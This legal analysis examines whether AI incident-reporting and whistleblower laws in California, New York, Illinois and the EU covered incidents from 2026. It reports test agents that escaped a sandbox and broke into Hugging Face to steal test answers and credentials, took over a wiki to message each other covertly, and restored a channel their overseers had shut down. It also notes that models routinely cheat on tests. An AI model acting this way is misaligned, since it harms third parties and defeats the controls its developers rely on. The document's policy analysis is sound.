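On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data sets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents responsible were its own. They used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. The agents left that environment and compromised Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without human instruction.

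In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) describe the financial harm as limited and mention no physical injury. The intruders did collect passwords and access keys for internal systems, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). OpenAI has said it learned of the matter only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

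### Did California's law require a report?

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. They were probably right, based on the wording of the law.

The break-in clearly falls outside the categories that depend on harm. OpenAI arguably lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt. The break-in also resembled one of the listed causes of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, but it caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

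That leaves deception. For the incident to qualify, all of the following would have to be true:

1. The models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring.
2. They did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.
3. The way they did it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena think the first condition may hold, since the models bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen information. But they also consider a more innocent explanation, that the models simply used every available means of solving the task. Later evidence gives this explanation some support. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes from an August presentation by two OpenAI employees that concealment was not the main problem. In parts of their written reasoning, the models appeared to recognise that their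 actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI's monitoring did not pick this out of an enormous volume of records. Much of what the models did seems closer to defeating a security control than to deceiving anyone.

The second condition is easier to meet. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI was not trying to test whether the models would attack a real company.

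Arnold and Llerena regard the third condition as the hardest. Most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and they see this break-in as far from a mass-casualty disaster. A regulator could reply that the models attacked a real company without human direction, and that a larger attack of the same kind is on the statutory list. The increase in risk would then come from the failure of OpenAI's controls as well as from the models' abilities. This argument is reasonable, but the law gives no baseline for measuring an increase, and the regulator would still have to prove deception.

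Arnold and Llerena also object that the definition requires somebody to know whether the model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown before deciding whether an event is reportable. Those are among the things a report should help the government find out. The law sets an exceptionally demanding test for a report that need contain little more than the date and a brief summary.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

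### What New York and Illinois would have required

Neither state's law was in force in July 2026. If the same break-in happened in January 2027, the developer would probably not have to report it, as in California, because the definition is identical. In that case, the 72-hour deadline would not apply.

The shorter deadline would matter if investigators found clear evidence of deception and increased risk. Suppose OpenAI had learned of its role on 16 July, the day of Hugging Face's announcement, and had filed a report on 21 July, the day it told the public. It would have met California's deadline ten days early and missed the other two by about two days.

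New York's new office could perhaps deal with similar incidents without new legislation, by using its rulemaking power to make developers report any case in which a model gains unauthorised access to somebody else's systems. Arnold and Llerena recommend this kind of rulemaking power because nobody can yet predict which incidents will be most informative. It is uncertain how far the office could go beyond the statute's definition, but a separate duty to report such access looks more defensible than a rule that rewrote the definition.

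### Did the AI Act require a report?

OpenAI informed the AI Office, so the question of whether it had to has not come before a court. Lawyers disagree about the answer. The case against a duty, which Küsters makes, depends mainly on the fact that one model was unreleased:

1. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market.
2. The reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models that are already on the market.
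3. The model that compromised Hugging Face was unreleased, and OpenAI was testing it internally.
4. OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the incident.

The Act's definitions support the second premise. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, interprets the exclusion of pre-release research models together with the definition of a provider. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. A model that has never left the laboratory seems to satisfy none of these definitions.

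The third premise is weaker, because it describes only one of the two models. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, a commentary from a European association of small technology firms, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. This suggests an argument in the other direction:

1. OpenAI had reporting duties for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model was on the EU market.
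2. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the break-in.
3. A model's behaviour may lead to a serious incident indirectly, so it need not be the main cause.
4. A serious cybersecurity breach is a serious incident.
5. OpenAI therefore had to report the break-in.

OpenAI could dispute the second step. It has said the unreleased model was mainly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If GPT-5.6 Sol contributed almost nothing to the break-in, basing the reporting duty on its presence would be artificial. But if its agents did part of the work, the exemption for testing before market release does not obviously help OpenAI, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released.

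Fischer and Presta also question the fourth step. They doubt that the break-in was a serious incident, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but a court could disagree. OpenAI would struggle to rely on this argument, though, because it signed the EU Code, which gives it five days to report a serious breach. A company that uses the Code to show that it complies with the Act can hardly ignore its deadline.

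The Act might also cover the unreleased model directly. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use, including testing of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because a developer needs to know before an incident whether the Act covers its test models.

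Another possible argument is that the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents were certainly acting in the real world once they reached Hugging Face. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute similarly argues that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" whenever an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. This is persuasive as policy but less so as a reading of the text, because "testing" in real-world conditions most naturally means a test planned to take place there, and OpenAI had planned to keep this one in a controlled environment.

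*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers believe the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope. On balance, the argument from GPT-5.6 Sol seems good enough to support a duty to report, but it depends on OpenAI having happened to include that model in the test. If the company had tested the unreleased model alone, the case for a duty would have rested on the Commission's uncertain view of internal use.

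OpenAI seems to have notified the Commission quickly. According to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other companies' systems, informed them before the incidents became public. If OpenAI learned of its role on 16 July and told the Commission before its announcement on 21 July, it met the EU Code's five-day deadline. However, this early contact may not have been a complete initial report, and the AI Office later requested more information.

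Other laws can require reports about the same event. HSF Kramer explains that the duty to report a personal data breach under UK and EU data protection law is the same whether the attacker is a human or an AI agent. That duty depends on whether the attacker reached personal data, and it falls mainly on the organisation that holds the data. A breach report would therefore cover Hugging Face's security and include little about why OpenAI's models behaved as they did.

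### RubyGems and the German wiki

Two less serious cases show how uncertain the EU threshold is. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation about the flaw.

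Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Its headline describes this as a failure to comply with the Act, which the facts don't establish. If OpenAI's account is correct, nothing on the statutory list happened. Even if the researchers are correct, an unsuccessful attempt to exploit a flaw might not be a serious breach. OpenAI would clearly have had a duty to report only if the agents had gained access and caused serious harm, or at least a breach covered by the Commission's guidelines. The incident was even further from California's reporting threshold than the one at Hugging Face.

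In the other case, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages to one another, producing roughly 18,000 posts. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this to the Commission. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving an incident report but would not say when OpenAI had sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the case. The Next Web's account is more specific, naming the official and quoting his remark that such reports are "not just a tick-box", but this does not resolve the conflict.

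Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty to report narrowly, because it had reported only the most serious known incident. But if OpenAI also reported the wiki incident, where nobody has shown measurable harm, it reported at least one event that the Act probably did not require it to. The Next Web points out that an incident without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline, because the EU Code sets deadlines by type of harm.

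### OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, and *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as the first major laboratory to call for changes. The proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

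The definition fits the Hugging Face incident well. The agents bypassed another company's security and obtained passwords and access keys, so no one would need to prove deception, injury or a billion dollars of damage. The definition would also cover models still in testing, which the AI Act may not.

The proposal is less useful for other incidents. It would probably not cover the German wiki incident, where the agents took over a site but are not known to have obtained anything confidential. By OpenAI's account, the agents in the RubyGems incident retrieved only public information, so the proposal would not cover that either, although the word "could" might bring it in if the researchers are right about the security flaw. The definition would also exclude a model that deleted a company's public records without reading any private ones. It would exclude a model that sabotaged its own developer's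 safety research as well, because no third party would be involved.

The proposed duty to monitor models would help Cal OES only if it came with a duty to report the findings within a fixed time. OpenAI's handling of another case shows why. According to Fischer and Presta, the company discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, but waited a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting for its internal investigation to finish. The EU Code's system of a quick first report and later updates would have addressed that problem.

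### Near misses and undiscovered incidents

GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* goes further than OpenAI by recommending that developers report near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A near miss can show the same weakness as an accident without the damage. According to Küsters, before the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI found its agents sharing information through an unauthorised channel and shut the channel down, but a model that was still running soon restored it. A regulator that had heard about the first discovery might have asked whether the fix was good enough. Neither EU nor state law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone at that stage.

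If every attempt by a model to cheat in a test were a reportable near miss, a small state office would receive thousands of reports and might overlook the important ones. Models often cheat in tests, and METR has found that they routinely do so on its hardest tasks. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports for many incidents, with rapid notice only for the most severe. A legislature could also limit reportable near misses to unauthorised access to systems outside the developer's control, which is much rarer than cheating and fairly easy to recognise. This would cover the Hugging Face incident and probably the German wiki incident, but not a model faking the result of an exercise.

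A developer can't report an incident it never notices, however the rules define one. Hugging Face found its own intruder, and outside researchers uncovered the wiki and the activity at RubyGems. Because the deadlines start with discovery or awareness, a developer that searches its records carefully takes on more duties than one that does not. To reduce this disincentive, GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data and make their agents easier to identify, so that a company can find out whose agent entered its systems.

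## Protection for employees who report risks

An employee may notice an incident that the developer's monitoring has missed, or know of one that managers have decided not to disclose. The frontier AI laws of California and Illinois protect employees who report such incidents. New York relies on its general labour law, and the EU on a directive that protects whistleblowers in many industries.

### California's two layers

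SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Frontier developers of any size may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports that a catastrophic risk is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger involves no breach of law. Covered employees may also report violations of SB 53. In both cases, they need reasonable cause to believe what they report.

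Under SB 53, covered employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list omits Cal OES, which is odd because Cal OES receives developers' own incident reports. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025), a critical commentary, says it is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This hardly matters, because another part of SB 53 has California's Attorney General review these reports, and the federal Attorney General is already a federal authority. A more serious uncertainty is whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority.

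The second layer is section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects all employees in every industry, but only when they have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a breach of law. They may report to a manager, a colleague who can investigate, or any government or law enforcement agency, including Cal OES.

SB 53 made this older law more useful by placing new duties on developers. A large developer that ignores its safety framework now violates a statute, so an accountant who finds out can report it with legal protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives other examples of violations, including misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to report incidents. Neither law expressly protects an employee who goes to the press.

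SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that departing staff would lose all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, objects that SB 53 does not mention such clawbacks. A covered employee could still argue that such an agreement "prevents" a report. Other staff would find that harder to argue, because the general law, as SB 53's official digest summarises it, refers to an employer's rules, regulations and policies but not to contracts.

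### The internal channel and lawsuits in California

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, for instance by posting a permanent workplace notice or sending a written notice each year. Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously within the company. They must update the person who reported every month on the investigation, and share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director whom the report accuses.

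An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed them. The institute also warns that companies may be able to work out who wrote a report, since few people are entitled to use the channel, and that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying to.

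If a developer dismisses a covered employee after a protected report, the lawsuit has two main steps:

1. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal.
2. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

This considerably helps employees, who rarely have access to the company's private discussions. A court can also order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law. The judge must consider whether refusing relief would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. Employees who win may recover their legal fees.

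Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not mentioning back pay or damages. However, the law's remedies add to those in other California laws, and the institute expects a successful whistleblower to be entitled to damages. Luskin also notes that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, which would not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, so deterrence depends mainly on private lawsuits.

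### What Illinois adds

Illinois copied the anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors almost word for word from SB 53, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents them as going beyond California's approach. Illinois did add its emergency management agency as a recipient of reports, and it replaced the Californian hotline with its own Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline.

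The most important change is that Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act. The new clause protects any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. METR notes that the clause, unlike older ones covering disclosures to government agencies and supervisors, does not name a recipient, so it may protect an employee who talks to a journalist. That reading is plausible, but relying on it without legal advice would be risky.

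The Illinois Whistleblower Act already covered any employee's good-faith report of a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, even if the danger was not catastrophic. The Act is therefore broader than the special protection in SB 315.

California's law may also be easier to enforce. SB 315 has no equivalent of California's clauses on legal fees, the burden of proof or temporary relief. It does not create a private right to sue or impose civil penalties for retaliation. A dismissed employee would therefore have to bring a claim under the Whistleblower Act.

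SB 315 also cites the wrong section when it exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests. It describes them as reports made under section 30, which does not concern whistleblowers. The relevant provisions are in section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but an employee worried about confidentiality might not want to rely on that.

### What New York removed

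The RAISE Act originally had its own whistleblower protections, which covered employees and contractors. The bill would have required employers to post notices of these protections and would have let victims of retaliation ask a court for temporary relief, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. Legislators removed the protections before Governor Hochul rewrote the bill. MultiState reports that the office of the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, explained the removal by saying it believed New York's Labor Law already covered "most (if not all)" of the same conduct.

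Bores was largely right. The 2021 amendments described in Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York's Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021) broadened Section 740 of the Labor Law, which had been very narrow. Employees may tell a supervisor or public body about conduct they reasonably believe breaks the law, whether or not the matter is part of their job. They may also report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI adds that New York protects contractors and that the danger can be to a single person.

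New York, however, does not require frontier developers to set up an anonymous reporting channel or send monthly updates. An engineer there may have good legal protection without knowing it, and may have only a manager to approach inside the company.

### The EU directive, the online tool and the Code

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws through appropriate channels. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and forbids any action that unjustifiably harms people because they made a report. The directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) attributes this date to the Commission. Some member states may have been late to update their national laws, so protection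 could depend on where a person works.

The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before that date. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* pointed out that early users were exposed to retaliation. They had some protection if the conduct they reported also broke another EU law listed in the directive.

The European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including shareholders and members of management bodies, according to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026). People can report in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, all without identifying themselves, according to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Pingen reports that feedback takes three to six months, while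 California's updates are monthly.

The AI Office also invites information about activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health or public trust, even if they do not violate the AI Act. The directive protects people who report breaches, so it might not cover someone who uses the tool to report a dangerous but lawful practice.

Under the EU Code, signatories also make a softer commitment to promote a healthy risk culture, for example by not retaliating against staff who give the authorities information about systemic risk. They should also tell workers about their whistleblower policy every year and maintain channels for raising concerns. A signatory that broke these terms would have to answer to the AI Office, but the Code itself does not give employees a right to sue.

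| Question | California, safety staff | California, all employees | Illinois | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees responsible for incident risk | All employees | All employees, with extra rights for safety staff | Employees and contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers and others |
| What may they report? | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breach of SB 53 | Breach of law | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger | Breach of law; substantial and specific danger | Breach of listed EU laws, now including the AI Act |
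| What must they believe? | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Good faith under the general act; reasonable cause under SB 315 | Reasonable belief | Reasonable grounds |
| Whom may they tell? | Attorney General, federal authority, manager, responsible colleague | Any government agency, manager, responsible colleague | Government agency or manager; possibly anyone about a breach of SB 315 | Supervisor or public body | Company channels and authorities, including the AI Office |
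| What must the developer set up? | Notice of rights; anonymous channel if it is a large developer | Nothing specific to AI | Same as for California's safety staff | Nothing specific to AI | Under the EU Code, yearly notice and reporting channels |
| What follows retaliation? | Lawsuit, temporary relief, legal fees | Lawsuit under the Labor Code | Claim under the Whistleblower Act | Claim under the Labor Law | Remedies in national law |

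### Three people with the same information

Suppose in January 2027 a large developer's test shows that its new model gives expert help with a pathogen that could cause an epidemic. A manager leaves the result out of the transparency report, and three people find out.

The first is a safety evaluator employed by the developer in San Francisco. Both Californian layers protect her. She can report the danger as a covered employee and the omission as a breach of SB 53. She can report the omission to Cal OES as well as the Attorney General. If the test had shown a danger to at most 30 people, the first layer would not apply, and she would need to find a breach of law to report.

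The second is a contractor who does the same work at the next desk. Neither layer protects him, and the developer could end his contract. He may still call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a legislative analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Confidentiality helps only as long as the developer cannot guess who called. If he has worked full-time for this one company for a long period, he could argue in court that he is legally an employee, an argument he would not need in New York or the EU.

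The third is an engineer in New York whose employer also sells the model in the EU. SB 53 does not protect her, because California's Labor Code governs only employment under Californian law. New York's Section 740 protects her if she tells her supervisor or a New York authority about the danger or the breach of the RAISE Act, even though safety is not her job.

She can also use the AI Office's tool, since she has a professional connection to the provider. But according to METR, the directive protects employees whose contracts are governed by EU law, and hers probably is not. A European regulator also probably does not count as a "public body" under New York law. Koch, a specialist in AI whistleblowing, similarly warns that regulators can take tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the informant, Digital Watch reports. Her safest course is to report in New York and, if she also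 contacts the AI Office, to do so anonymously. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, notes that US insiders may also qualify for protection from the Securities and Exchange Commission, though presumably only if their report relates to securities law, for example because the company misled investors.

### Did SB 53 leave most workers out?

Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments in early September 2025 narrowed this to employees with responsibility for incident risk. The Assembly committee's analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opposition. An expert group convened by Governor Newsom had recommended covering contractors and third parties. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railways protect more workers than SB 53 does.

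Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, said the protections had been "winnowed down to only certain people". Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that wider coverage would let more people misuse the protections and that companies had legitimate worries about trade secrets. SB 53 protects only reports to the authorities and inside the company, not leaks to the press, which weakens the argument about trade secrets.

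SB 53 protects covered employees who report dangers that have not yet caused any harm, so some of the criticism goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press claims that employees generally have protection only once harm has occurred, and Luskin reads the law similarly. Both rely on the definition of a critical safety incident, but that definition determines whose job qualifies as "covered". A separate clause sets out what covered employees may report.

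The law may also cover more employees than critics expect. The whistleblower chapter's own definition of a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only loss of property, so security staff could qualify. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify, though a court could read the definition more narrowly.

The main reply to the critics is that section 1102.5 protects everyone else. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, which criticizes the law from the opposite direction, argues that California already had significant general protections and that the new ones have serious side effects. The reply is right about breaches of law, but section 1102.5 does not help contractors. The reply also fails when a developer follows a weak framework exactly. A product engineer who saw that the company's tests miss an obvious danger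 would have no protection under section 1102.5 if nobody had broken a law or misled anyone.

California could close much of this gap by extending its general law to substantial and specific dangers, as New York and Illinois have done. Luskin prefers a federal solution, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and contractors throughout the industry, and require only that they report in good faith.

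### Public information about use

California has not yet had to publish figures on the use of its special protections, because the Attorney General's yearly reports on covered employees' disclosures are required only from 1 January 2027. They will not include reports that stayed inside a company or went only to a federal authority. Illinois's provisions also take effect on 1 January 2027, but the yearly report required by SB 315 covers incidents and need not count employees' disclosures. The European Commission's page about its reporting tool does not give the number of reports the AI Office has received.

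## Enforcers, penalties and starting dates

A warning from an employee or a rival has little effect unless an authority has the power to follow it up. California's Attorney General has been able to enforce SB 53 since January 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Enforcement in New York and Illinois will begin in 2027.

### When the duties start

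| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties, for models that reach the market on or after this date |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53, with its penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the EU duties |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act, with its penalties; SB 315, beginning with disclosure statements |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties, for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
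| 1 January 2028 | Illinois's requirements for safety frameworks and audits |

The EU's duties therefore applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding "technical compliance dialogues", which are informal discussions about whether a company meets the rules. A provider that broke the rules in March 2026 faced no formal action at the time, though the Commission could presumably act if the breach continued into August.

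The Digital Omnibus did not change these dates for general-purpose models. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028.

One company can have models from both before and after the August 2025 cutoff. Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, for example, were all released before then, so their developers have until August 2027 to make them comply if they still offer them in the EU. A developer might argue that a heavily updated version of an early 2025 model is legally still the same model and so also has until 2027.

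### What the AI Office can do

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that the office would normally use in order:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model, including its source code.
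3. Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider before using the second or third power. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. EU competition cases often end this way, without a formal finding that the company broke the law.

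A provider does not need the Commission's approval to release a model in the EU, although The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* says the Commission can demand an evaluation before release. Access to unreleased or restricted models has still caused friction. The EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos before the company agreed in June 2026. During that time, a Commission spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the AI Office would make sure it got access, if needed, once its powers began. The approaching start date may have helped persuade Anthropic.

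The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is a breach even if the model turns out to be safe. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum fine for these procedural breaches as for the others, although Christoph gives a lower one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million.

Because the Commission imposes these fines itself, a case cannot stall with a slow national authority, as some data protection cases have. The main constraint is staff. Christoph calls the unit that supervises systemic-risk models small and the supply of qualified outside evaluators even smaller, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU employ at least 160 people to do this work by 2030. The office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to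 the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Companies that build products on a model have their own channel for reporting its provider.

### What the states can do

In all three states, the Attorney General enforces the law by filing a civil suit, and a court decides whether the developer broke the law and how much it must pay. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The superseded June text of New York's RAISE Act set both figures ten times higher.

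In Illinois, only the Attorney General can sue over a breach, according to Latham & Watkins, so anyone injured by a model would have to rely on another law. New York has a second enforcer, the new office in its Department of Financial Services. The office can make rules and charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct a false one. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may want a similar role in AI.

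None of the three laws gives officials the power to evaluate a model or remove it from the market. An attorney general who wanted to stop a dangerous experiment would have to seek a court order, probably under a different statute.

### The maximum fines for two companies

Suppose two companies without affiliates have each trained a frontier model and broken the rules in the EU and all three states. One has annual turnover of €200 million and the other €20 billion. For simplicity, the figures below use an exchange rate of one dollar per euro.

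For the smaller company, 3% of turnover is €6 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is 7.5% of its turnover. For the larger company, 3% is €600 million, and that is the maximum fine. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that level, the maximum fine stays at €15 million, so smaller companies risk a larger share of their turnover.

The smaller company would owe no general penalties under the state laws, because it is not a large developer.

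| Maximum penalty | Turnover of €200 million | Turnover of €20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €15 million | €600 million |
| California, one violation | None | $1 million |
| California, ten violations | None | $10 million |
| New York or Illinois, one violation | None | $1 million |
| New York or Illinois, ten violations | None | $28 million |

The $28 million is $1 million for the first violation plus $3 million for each of the other nine. California's Attorney General would have to prove 600 violations, each serious enough for the full penalty, to match the EU's maximum for the larger company. New York or Illinois would have to prove about 200.

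### How many violations?

The EU's maximum penalty depends on the company's size, while the states' maximum depends on how many violations a court counts. If a large developer's framework promises five safety tests before every release, and the developer skips all five for four new models, a court could count one violation (the decision to ignore the framework), four (the improper releases) or 20 (the missed tests). The maximum would be $1 million, $4 million or $20 million in California, and $1 million, $10 million or $58 million in New York.

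Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies which of these is right. New York and Illinois also set a higher amount for subsequent violations, but a developer could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it happens after a court has ruled on an earlier one. On that reading, the penalty for 20 missed tests in a single lawsuit would be at most $20 million.

Counting violations by the day would produce much larger penalties. In California, a framework missing for 100 days could cost a developer up to $100 million. But New York's legislators set a daily penalty only for disclosure statements, which suggests that they did not intend one elsewhere, and California's law has no daily penalty. Counting each missed test as a separate violation would strengthen the incentive to write vague frameworks, because a developer that promises only "appropriate testing" can perhaps break that promise only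 once.

### The EU's requests for information

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and how they train their models.

The Commission did not name the recipients. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said that some providers received no request because officials had already been in close dialogue with them. A company that received no request may therefore have been unusually cooperative, or officials may have considered it unimportant.

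The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their models' break-ins at other organisations, according to Constantin's summary of an October Euronews report. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient. In a speech that month, Virkkunen said the office's requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, but she did not name either company.

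This matters for the legal argument over whether the Act covers testing before release. Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the July break-in, the AI Office can ask how the company secures and monitors the models it already sells in Europe, and the answers will probably describe the same staff and systems. If OpenAI refused to answer, arguing that the Act exempts research, it would risk a fine for refusing and might have to defend that argument in court.

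The Commission had not announced a fine against a general-purpose model provider by early December 2026, which is not surprising after four months. Christoph draws a comparison with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The AI Office has also said it prefers to start with dialogue. This could resolve many problems quickly, but if the dialogues end in vague assurances, companies will learn that they can wait the office out.

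### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute was about OpenAI's own framework, which called for extra safety measures if a model was sufficiently autonomous. OpenAI denied any violation.

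The Midas Project's argument ran roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI's framework required extra measures for a model with this level of capability and autonomy.
2. OpenAI could not show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy, because an earlier and weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks without help.
3. OpenAI released the model without the extra measures.
4. A large developer that does not follow its framework violates SB 53.

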